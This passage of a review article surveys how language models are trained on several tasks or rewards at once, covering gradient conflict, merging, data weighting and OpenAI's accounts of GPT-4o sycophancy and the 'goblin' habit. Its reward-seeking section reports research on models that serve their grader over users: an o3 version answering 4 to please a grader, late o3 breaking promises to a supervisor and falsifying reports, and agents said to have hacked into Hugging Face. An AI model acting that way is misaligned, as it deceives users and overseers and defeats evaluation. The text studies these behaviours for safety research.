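The length of each stage matters too. With four passes of chat followed by two of mathematics, Qwen scored 61.6 in mathematics and 47.2 in chat, about the same as the two specialists in the table above. Doubling the mathematics stage as well brought chat back down to 40.3. With three stages, training on mathematics, then chat, then instructions left the mathematics score at 0.9, while starting with chat left it at 59.9. The near-total collapse to 0.9 looks more like a failure of format than a gradual loss of skill.

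Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used a similar order at a larger scale in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in five stages: human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. They separated the domains partly for practical reasons. Checking a mathematics answer is far faster than running code, so a mixed batch has to wait for its slowest checks. Separate stages also let the developer choose answer lengths and other settings for each domain.

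Compared with its starting point, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 17.9 points on ArenaHard, a chat test, 19.4 on an instruction-following test, 7.3 on AIME 2025, and 15.1 on a coding test. Wang and colleagues write that later stages rarely lowered earlier scores and sometimes raised them. They attribute some of the improvement in reasoning to the first stage, which made answers less wordy.

The chat and instruction gains are the most informative because they lasted through several later stages. They show that sequential training can avoid the collapses that Cai and colleagues saw. But they measure progress from the starting model, so they don't show how close the final model came to a specialist in each domain. *CARE-RL* gives a rough idea of how much a smaller model loses. It trained the model on instructions, then chat, then mathematics, and the instruction score fell from 38.6 after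 the first stage to 36.7 after the last, losing about a fifth of the first stage's gain.

*CARE-RL* addresses this by comparing each later update with the changes from earlier stages. It enlarges the parts that point the same way by 20% and shrinks those that point the opposite way by 80%. Adding this step to a version with the same reward model raised scores from 62.0 to 62.9 in mathematics, from 45.0 to 46.9 in chat and from 37.0 to 38.1 in instruction following.

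### Whether gradient conflict predicts the damage

Two studies found that measuring gradient conflict mostly doesn't reveal which updates do harm, although it should if conflict caused most interference. In Ding and colleagues' mixed training, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost perpendicular over the whole network, so they neither conflicted nor agreed overall. They conflicted in some modules but agreed in others, and the two effects cancelled out.

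Lin and colleagues tested the prediction more directly. Starting from the same model each time, they made one update on mathematics and one on chat, then measured how much the chat update had harmed mathematics. The harm was sometimes substantial even when the two gradients agreed. Gradient measures correlated only weakly with harm, at −0.19 for the whole network and −0.22 for separate modules.

The proposed alternative is to compare consecutive steps. One update may make a certain word less likely in a mathematics answer, and the next may make it more likely again, which undoes part of the first. The amount of this reversal had a correlation of 0.40 with damage, which is better, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.69, so the advantage is uncertain.

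Ding and colleagues have the strongest evidence that the damage is located in specific parts of the model. After the question-answering stage, they restored selected weights to their values from before that stage. They chose neurons that were active in both domains, had changed a lot and had moved against the direction of mathematics training. Restoring 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20.4% of the loss in mathematics, while restoring a random 1.3% made mathematics slightly worse. Restoring a larger selection of 9.8%, which included parts of the attention blocks, recovered 57.4% of the loss and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points.

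Gradient surgery has had mixed results. The table gives overall averages, which aren't comparable between studies.

| Model and domains | Plain mixing | Surgery on whole network | Surgery by module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, two domains | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 7B, two domains | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama 8B, three domains | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 7B, three domains | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |
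| Qwen 30B, four domains | 43.0 | | 45.6 |
| Qwen 8B, four domains | 35.1 | | 32.7 |

The first four rows come from Cai and colleagues and the last two from Lin and colleagues. Surgery by module beat plain mixing in five of the six rows. It added less than three minutes to a 30-hour run, but it needs extra memory to store every domain's gradient.

The gains vary a lot, however. For Qwen with two domains, most of the improvement in chat came from AlpacaEval, the test on which plain mixing had failed, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. With a third domain, plain mixing no longer had a problem with chat, and surgery added only 0.4 points overall. In the last row, surgery cut the coding score from 21.2% to 8.8%.

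Lin and colleagues' own method reduces reversals between steps. At each step, it gives one domain more weight than the others and discourages training from raising the probabilities of words from that domain whose probabilities the previous step lowered. It averaged 48.2 on the 30-billion-parameter model and 37.4 on the 8-billion-parameter one, the best result on both. On the smaller model, a simple penalty for drifting from the starting model did almost as well, at 37.0. The method is sensitive to its settings. Without the extra weight for one domain, the average fell to 18.2, below the untrained model's 22.4.

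### Merging and distillation

Merging separately trained specialists avoids conflicts during training but can create new ones when their parameters are combined. In *To Mix or To Merge*, simply averaging the parameters of the five specialists produced a model that scored 53.7 over the nine tests, compared with 61.2 for the mixed model. Merging them with TIES scored 61.0. When Cai and colleagues averaged a mathematics specialist and a chat specialist, the merged model retained its mathematics performance (59.6) but scored only 6.9 on chat.

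Merging two specialists at a time shows which pairs are compatible. Adding the mathematics specialist to the coding specialist lowered one coding score from 65.0 to 60.4, while adding the tool-use specialist raised it to 66.5. The drop is surprising because mathematics training alone had improved coding, and it shows that two sets of changes can each help with a task and still work badly together.

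On-policy distillation had the highest average in *To Mix or To Merge*, at 61.6, but its lead over mixed training is too small to be meaningful, and the developer has to train all the specialist models first. In *CARE-RL*, distillation from the best checkpoint for each domain averaged 49.8, against 48.3 for ordinary sequential training and 47.8 for mixing. Distillation therefore looks like a sound choice when specialists already exist, but the evidence for training them just to distill them is weaker.

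One test in *To Mix or To Merge* does separate the methods clearly. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer and asked whether that reasoning could support a correct answer. Averaged over four domains, the model before reinforcement learning scored 83.3, the specialists between 77.0 and 91.1, and the distilled model 81.0. The mixed model scored 58.1, and only 27.5 on instruction following. Ordinary benchmarks would miss such a loss, just as they can miss habits that spread between conditions in released products. But the researchers used only one prompt and counted any verdict they couldn't extract as negative, so some of the drop may come from the mixed model not answering in the required format.

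## Reports from production training runs

Companies that train commercial chatbots combine more kinds of feedback than most controlled experiments do, and they seldom publish the details. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which a reward had unintended effects on a released model. In the first, a reward based on users' ratings helped make ChatGPT flatter people. In the second, a reward meant for one optional personality led the model to mention goblins in conversations unrelated to that personality.

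### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to a new version of GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the problem, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several reward signals score each answer during training on qualities such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

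This can happen even if nobody alters the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer gets 0.74 in total and the flattering one 0.66, so training still favours honesty. If the ratings have 40% of the weight, the totals are 0.68 and 0.72, and training favours flattery. The switch comes when the ratings have a third of the weight. (OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.)

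A threshold like this would also explain why OpenAI didn't detect the problem when it tested changes separately. The company tests many small adjustments one at a time and then combines them in a single model. Two adjustments that each favoured agreeable answers as much as a 20% weight on ratings would be harmless alone but harmful together. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that each change had looked beneficial individually, but the combination may have made the model more sycophantic. The other changes included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

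The episode resembles disagreement between annotators more than interference between mathematics and chat. The developer had to decide how much the primary reward and users' ratings should each count because both applied to every prompt, unlike Anthropic's standards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem for a related reason. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. This was much the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so a model trained to please users would do well. OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but no test that could delay a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users seemed to like the model. It later called this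 the wrong decision and promised to block launches over problems of this kind, even when the numbers look good.

### The goblin episode

The second case began with a seemingly harmless change in ChatGPT's vocabulary. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the change to a setting that let users choose a personality for ChatGPT.

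One of the personality choices, Nerdy, instructed the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. A joke spreading across the internet would probably have affected the personalities more evenly.

OpenAI then took answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

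This explained the goblins in the Nerdy personality, but a third of the mentions came from outside it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the Nerdy reward applied only when the instructions were present.

A proportional rise is easy to overlook. If 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of other answers mention goblins, and both rates double, the Nerdy personality still accounts for the same share of all mentions. A developer who looked only at that share would think the habit was confined to one personality, even as it grew in all of them. One would expect a proportional rise if training raised the word's odds by a similar factor in every context, through parameters that all the personalities share.

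The habit spread even though the model's instructions always showed whether the Nerdy personality was in use. Identifying the task in the input therefore doesn't guarantee that behaviour learned on one task will stay out of others.

### How reused answers carried the habit forward

Developers often train a new model to imitate answers that earlier models wrote, a step called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes how this can create a feedback loop that amplifies a small bias. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful answers contain a distinctive word. Training with this reward makes the word more common in the model's answers. Some of those answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use the word.

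OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal habits, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The order of events supports this explanation. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left the Nerdy responses out of the comparison. Retiring the personality removed the instructions that brought out the habit most strongly, but GPT-5.5 had still learned the habit from its training data.

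OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered the words out of its training data. It also added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool.

Reusing answers as training data is a form of pooling, because it can put text written under one reward into a dataset used for every purpose. If the developer doesn't keep the instructions that produced an answer, the new model can't learn that the style belonged to one personality. Training a final model to imitate many specialist models could pass on habits in the same way.

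### Trait hitchhiking

A reward can make a habit more common without anyone having intended to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology:

change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait. For goblins, it could be 1 if the answer contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The factor ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. Δs is the change in an answer's own trait score. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, since an answer that contains "goblin" contains it whichever version of the model wrote it.

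Suppose 10% of answers mention a goblin, and a training step multiplies the probability of each of them by 1.2. The probabilities must still add up to one, so those of the other answers are multiplied by about 0.98. Mentions rise from 10% to 12%, and this increase equals the covariance between mentioning a goblin and the multiplier, 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. If the answers that mention a goblin kept the same relative advantage for ten steps, mentions would reach about 46%. The advantage may come entirely from something else in those answers, such as their humour.

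Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions whose prompts each suggested an answer. The share of correct suggestions varied from 10% to 90% between runs. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers then measured how much a wrong suggestion could change the model's answers. The total they calculated from the covariances closely matched the change they measured directly.

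That match is to be expected, because the equation is true of any training step. Calculating ω requires the model from after the step, so the equation describes a change that has already happened and can't predict one from the rewards alone. It also doesn't explain why goblins spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions. The equation would include the increase in those answers' probability, but the shared parameters caused that increase.

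Covariance also can't show whether the trait itself earned the reward. The paper mentions a 1982 field study in which the biologist Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of male widowbirds, and the males with longer tails mated more successfully. This suggests that females respond to the tail itself and not only to some quality that usually goes with it. The equivalent test for goblins would be to add "goblin" to an otherwise unchanged answer and score it again. OpenAI compared different answers to the same task, which doesn't show whether its reward favoured the creatures or something else about the answers that mentioned them.

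### The value of company accounts as evidence

These two accounts show that feedback meant for one purpose can change a widely used product. OpenAI could trace causes that outsiders couldn't have found, because it had the reward scores, the training data and the answers from each stage. The evidence for the goblin explanation is strong because the reward audit, the usage figures, the rates during training and the fine-tuning data all support it.

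But neither account includes a single-task baseline. OpenAI didn't report retraining GPT-4o without the thumbs-up signal, or training GPT-5.4 without the Nerdy reward. The nearest comparison is the previous release, which differed in several ways at once. The accounts also don't show whether the added rewards did more good than harm. OpenAI still considers users' ratings a useful signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

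The two accounts also can't show how often pooling goes wrong in production. OpenAI had a reason to explain these problems because users had complained about both. It had less reason to write about problems that nobody outside the company noticed, or about the many times that adding a reward caused no trouble.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Reward-seeking is much harder to detect than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a test program or a system that monitors the model after release.

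One example involves a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in its training. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray piece of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains that reward-seeking and reward hacking (exploiting the scorer) can each occur without the other. A well-known program learned to steer a boat in circles in a racing game because this earned points. That was reward hacking, but the program had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model that decided against cheating on a coding test because a grader would probably notice would be seeking reward, even though it behaved exactly as its designers wished.

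That second case makes the effects of pooling harder to measure. A reward-seeking model can match or beat a single-task baseline on every test because it is trying to pass them. The harm would appear only when the grader is absent or easy to fool. Meinke points to an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that particular action, so the agents must have derived it from a more general pursuit of high scores.

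### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A model trained on one task can learn whatever works for that task. If it trains on hundreds of tasks, it practices a strategy that works on all of them far more than a trick that works on one. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, turns this argument into a mathematical toy model.

The model divides every attempt at a task into two types, those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that don't. Each type has its own success rate. Training makes the more successful type more common and improves each type's success rate in proportion to how often the system uses it. Both types can eventually reach a perfect success rate.

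On a single task, this makes reward-seeking compete with the ordinary approach. Suppose the system reasons about the reward in 1% of attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those and 50% of the others. Training will make reward-seeking more common. But the ordinary approach gets 99 times as much practice, and if it reaches perfect performance soon enough, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stops becoming more common. Reward-seeking can win if its initial advantage is large enough, or if it improves quickly enough to overtake the ordinary approach.

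When training covers several tasks, or environments, practice in one also has some effect in the others. The essay assumes that reward-seeking transfers at least as well as the local skills. If so, and if reward-seeking has an initial advantage, adding environments helps it become dominant over them. The number of environments needed depends on how common reward-seeking was at the start, and each tenfold reduction in that initial rate multiplies the number by about the same factor. Simulations in which the environments varied in difficulty and similarity gave the same general result.

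Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed it to quantify arguments that had been mostly qualitative, and checked it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

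A simplified calculation shows why fixed compute matters. Suppose each training update gives one unit of practice in its own environment. In every other environment, it also gives half a unit of practice for a general strategy, but only 0.05 units for a local skill. The table doesn't account for how often the model uses each approach.

| Environments | Updates in each | Total updates | Practice per environment, general strategy | Practice per environment, local skill |
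|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 550 | 145 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 5,050 | 595 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 505 | 59.5 |

In the second row, the developer adds environments and compute together. The general strategy gains more, but the local skill also gets four times as much practice and might still reach perfect performance. In the third row, the total stays at 1,000 updates, and the general strategy gets only 8% less practice while the local skill gets 59% less.

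The same argument applies to any skill that transfers well. One reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also generalises widely and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Careful reading and checking one's work transfer well too, and they are a large part of why developers pool tasks. Variety therefore favours general strategies, but whether it favours reward-seeking depends on how much reward-seeking adds to the honest strategies. Another reader suggested that if reward-seeking relies on local skill in each environment, a model may do better by just improving that skill.

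The essay acknowledges other weaknesses. It assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about the reward doesn't help with attempts that do involve such thinking, which it calls probably pretty unrealistic. It also treats each attempt as purely one type or the other, and simply adds up the effects of transfer. Its results are a reason to test the hypothesis, but they don't show that real models behave this way.

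### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run for o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so these weren't the versions OpenAI released.

Observing a model's behaviour isn't enough to detect reward-seeking, because a model that serves the user and one that serves the grader act identically whenever the same action satisfies both. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but took the action it favoured in 39% to 42%. The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader and measured whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly.

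They made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the Python language) and users preferred ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − rate when the grader rewards ordinary loops

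If the rates were 70% and 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A positive gap means the model followed the grader more than the users. Documents about comprehensions could make any model use them more often, but reversing both preferences would largely cancel out this effect because it would be present in both copies.

The researchers used documents because a model might not believe an odd claim in its prompt, or might recognise it as a test. They also ran comparisons without the grader that pitted users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another.

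Across 14 programming evaluations and three features of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to grow from early to late versions of o3, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. Training had apparently made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

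A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it couldn't complete its task without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task completed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

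| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader in both conditions, even when the documents described the company's leadership as wanting the opposite. Its rate of breaking promises was already close to 87% before the extra training, so that figure doesn't mean the documents taught it to break promises. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed the rate. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

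*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, describes how they checked the method. They trained three models, each to please a known authority (users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and the method identified the right one for each model on short Python tasks. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. The model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap rose far less for the model based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to hack less thoroughly.

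This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during o3's training, but it doesn't show whether the variety of tasks caused the growth. The late version had received more training than the early one, and the experiment included no version trained for as long on fewer kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues argue that following the grader is a general strategy that works across many environments, which could explain the growth. But longer training on a narrow set of tasks might have had the same effect, particularly if their graders were easy to exploit. The gpt-oss-120b result suggests that the kind of behaviour a reward encourages can matter a great deal, whatever the number of tasks.

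### The attempt to find the effect in Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), a researcher who writes as vigji tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after its training on verifiable rewards. vigji used the same approach with opposing sets of documents and reports that the effect did not replicate. Anyone can check this work because the code, documents and every output are public, whereas the o3 versions are available only to OpenAI and those it chooses to work with.

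The Olmo result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always produces reward-seeking. It is also hard to reconcile with Meinke's remark that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, unless he meant only the most advanced ones. But it comes from a single project done during a training course, and it doesn't refute the finding about o3. The two models differ in capabilities, training tasks and length of training. A weaker model may be less able to work out what a grader rewards. A gap near zero can also mean that the documents didn't change the model's beliefs, in which case even a strong reward-seeker would show no effect.

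Comparing Olmo versions from before and after reinforcement learning also can't show whether variety matters, because the amount of training again differs between them. A direct test would train copies of one starting model for the same number of steps, one on 5 kinds of task and the other on 50, and compare their grader gaps. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar small-scale experiment, in which researchers would first teach a language model to reason about reward in some of its attempts, then train it on single environments and on larger and larger sets of them. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking should be able to take over from a weaker initial tendency when the set is larger.

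## Trials of weighting the data

Merging datasets without choosing any weights still weights each one by its share of the examples. The five preference datasets that Zeng and colleagues used have 214,440 training pairs in total, of which 92,858 are for summaries. In a plain mixture, summaries would have 43% of the weight and web-based answers only 8%.

Difficulty also affects how much influence a dataset has. In Bradley-Terry training, a pair has more effect when the model assigns its label a low probability. A pair whose rejected answer gets a probability of 0.9 has nine times the effect of one whose rejected answer gets 0.1. A dataset with many hard or mislabelled pairs therefore has more influence than its size suggests.

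Developers can instead choose weights for whole datasets, groups or single examples. The best-weight formula for averages requires the true difference between two tasks, which developers rarely know, so most of these methods adjust the weights during training.

### Weights for datasets

Zeng and colleagues' scheme, MORE (multi-objective reward learning), treats a reward model's score as the sum of a shared part, common to all the datasets, and a drift specific to each one. Training can widen the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer by increasing either part. MORE is meant to limit the drift. It minimises a weighted sum of the datasets' losses and chooses new weights for every batch:

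1. Draw 16 pairs from each of the five datasets.
2. Calculate each dataset's gradient, but only for the final layer that outputs the score, since the full gradient has billions of entries.
3. Find the weights, none negative and adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible.
4. Update the whole model using those weights.

In the earlier example, plain mixing of the conflicting gradients (3, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) harmed the second task. The shortest weighted sum of these gradients is (0.14, 0.64), with weights of 0.21 on the first and 0.79 on the second. A small step in that direction improves both tasks at the same rate.

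But the calculation can't separate drift from shared preferences. If the gradients were (3, 0) and (1, 0), the datasets would agree completely, yet all the weight would go to the second. In practice, MORE favours datasets with short gradients, regardless of why they are short.

The table compares MORE with mixing the five datasets equally. Accuracies are averages over the five test sets.

| Reward model | Accuracy, equal mix | Accuracy, MORE | Calibration error, equal mix | Calibration error, MORE | Calibration error, specialists |
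|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 62.6% | 63.3% | 0.0541 | 0.0364 | 0.0362 |
| 2.8 billion | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0.0456 | 0.0366 | 0.0342 |
| 7 billion | 70.1% | 70.3% | 0.0570 | 0.0458 | 0.0334 |
| 13 billion | 70.9% | 70.3% | 0.0561 | 0.0502 | 0.0275 |

MORE made little difference to accuracy. Its one noticeable gain, for the smallest model, came mostly from summaries, while accuracy on web answers fell by 2.6 points. It lowered calibration error at every size, but never below the specialists' level. Part of that improvement may come from smaller score gaps. A developer could shrink the gaps with almost no extra work by dividing every score by a constant after training.

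The equal mix was already a reasonable choice of weights, so MORE might help more where one dataset is far larger than the rest.

The alignment results look better. GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained on answers picked by MORE's reward model to the one trained on answers picked by the equal-mix reward model, by 44% to 34% with the smallest reward model and 45% to 34% with the next smallest. But the gain may not extend to both helpfulness and harmlessness. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, MORE reduced the chatbot's perplexity (how badly it predicts a text) from 16.93 to 11.97 on helpfulness data but raised it from 8.69 to 9.96 on harmlessness data. Both smaller reward models showed the same pattern.

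### Weights for groups

Other researchers change the goal of training, from a low average loss to a low loss for whichever group is worst off. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply this to DPO and a related method, IPO. (Their method shares the initials GRPO with group relative policy optimisation but is unrelated to it.)

Each group has a weight. When training draws an example from a group, it multiplies the group's weight by an exponential of the example's loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start at 0.5 each, with losses of 0.4 and 0.9 and a step size of 0.5. After one update to both, the weights would be 0.44 and 0.56, and after ten rounds with the same losses, they would be 0.08 and 0.92. The procedure also corrects for group size, so a small group keeps its influence even though training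 seldom draws from it.

The earlier 60–40 split between A and B shows what this can cost when the input doesn't identify the group.

| Training | Probability that A is preferred | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Worst-group | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Worst-group training helps the minority, but the average loss rises and the model becomes indifferent between A and B, which satisfies nobody. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by naming the group in the prompt, so one model can learn a different answer for each group. The weights then mainly affect how well the model learns each group's preferences.

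In the simulations, one group had four times as many examples as the other. When size was the only difference, weighting examples by the inverse of their group's size did nearly as well as worst-group training. Worst-group training did clearly better when one group's preferences were also harder to learn.

The researchers also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most popular answer as preferred over another option picked at random. Across five runs, worst-group training reduced the model's loss on the worst-off country and raised its accuracy there. The two countries that the method gave more weight already had the worst results before preference training began, so the method was correcting a weakness of the starting model. The researchers compared it with ordinary pooled training, not with a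 separate model for each country, so the results don't show how much harm from pooling remained. Using only the most popular answer also hides any disagreement within a country.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance, and suggest minimising a blend of that group's loss and the average loss. In *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), Ramesh, Ji and colleagues measured this trade-off in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on easy, medium and hard versions of three kinds of puzzle. With a strong emphasis on the worst task, accuracy on that task was 16 points higher than under ordinary GRPO and 6 points higher than under DAPO, a variant that skips prompts from which the model can't learn. But average accuracy fell as the emphasis increased.

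The strictest version failed in a different way, by putting nearly all the weight on whichever task was worst at the time and almost ignoring an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. The researchers fixed this by also considering how fast each task was improving, so that a weak task already making progress wouldn't take all the weight.

A task's influence also depends on more than its weight, because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the sampled answers earn the same reward. If this happens on 80% of one task's prompts and 20% of another's, equal weights give the second task four times the influence. *Multi-Task GRPO* therefore resamples prompts until each task's share of the useful prompts in a batch roughly matches its intended share.

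Groups can be defined by difficulty as well as by person or subject. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts this way so that common or easy ones don't dominate. Small groups of any kind can lead to overfitting. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a large network can memorise a small group's training examples and still do badly on new ones. Strong regularisation and early stopping reduce the problem.

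Group weights also leave the data within each group unchanged, although the group's prompts or preferences may differ once the model is in use. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) trains against small changes to both and limits how far the group weights can move. With a limit of 0.1, for instance, a group with 20% of the data can have at most 30% of the weight. The guaranteed bound on the error in the model's parameters shrinks with roughly the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many examples from that group.

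### Weights for single examples

A single weight for a whole dataset applies equally to its good and bad labels. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) instead give each example its own weight and look for weights that lower the loss on a small, trusted target set.

Suppose a model's only output is the weighted average of two ratings, 4 and 8, and the target is 5. With both weights at 1, the output is 6 and the squared error is 1. Differentiating the error shows that increasing the first weight would reduce the error and increasing the second would raise it at the same rate. Changing the weights to 1.2 and 0.8 moves the output to 5.6 and cuts the error to 0.36.

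In a reward model, an example's weight affects the target loss through hundreds of later parameter updates. Driss and colleagues differentiate through those updates to find how a tiny change in each example's weight would have changed the target loss, then adjust the weights accordingly. To save compute, they usually split a training run into ten segments and make this adjustment after each one. Looking only one update ahead, as some earlier methods do, worked much worse.

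The main training set has 155,577 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. One target set covers STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), with 6,796 pairs for choosing the weights and another 6,796 for testing. Weighting lowered the STEM test loss of a reward model with half a billion parameters from 0.6631 to 0.5572. A model that gave every answer a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little about STEM preferences. Weighting raised the geometric mean probability of the preferred answer from 0.515 to 0.573.

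That comparison favours weighting, because only the weighted model used STEM data. In a fairer test, Driss and colleagues started with 33,000 Arena pairs and a fixed number of STEM pairs. Using 250 of the STEM pairs to choose the weights and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them, for every number of STEM pairs they tried. A few target examples can therefore be more useful for choosing weights than as extra training data. But they don't report a model trained on the STEM pairs alone, so it isn't clear whether weighting removed negative transfer or only reduced it.

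Weighting also beat methods that score each example's usefulness and discard the lowest scorers. The best of these, TRAK, reached a STEM loss of 0.619, compared with 0.578 for weighting in the same set of tests. TRAK did best when it discarded about a tenth of the data. All three selection methods did very badly when they discarded 90%, possibly because this changed how answer length related to preference in the data. After TracIn's cut, the shorter answer was preferred in 81% of the remaining pairs, compared with 40% in the full dataset.

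### Synthetic labels, bots and larger models

Driss and colleagues also tested whether weighting could make cheap labels useful. They used Gemini 3 Flash to relabel Arena pairs, and its labels matched the human ones 68% of the time. The target set for this test, called Expert, contained human preferences on sophisticated, specialised Arena prompts.

Without weighting, adding 110,000 synthetic labels to 45,000 human ones (making the mixture 71% synthetic) made a reward model do worse on Expert. With weighting, the model trained on the mixture did better than one trained on the human labels alone, whether or not those were weighted. Giving all the synthetic labels a single lower weight might have achieved much of this improvement, but the researchers don't report trying it.

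They also added 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. These did the most damage when there were few human examples, and weighting almost always repaired the damage. The weights on the bots' examples fell during training, although the method had no information about which examples came from bots.

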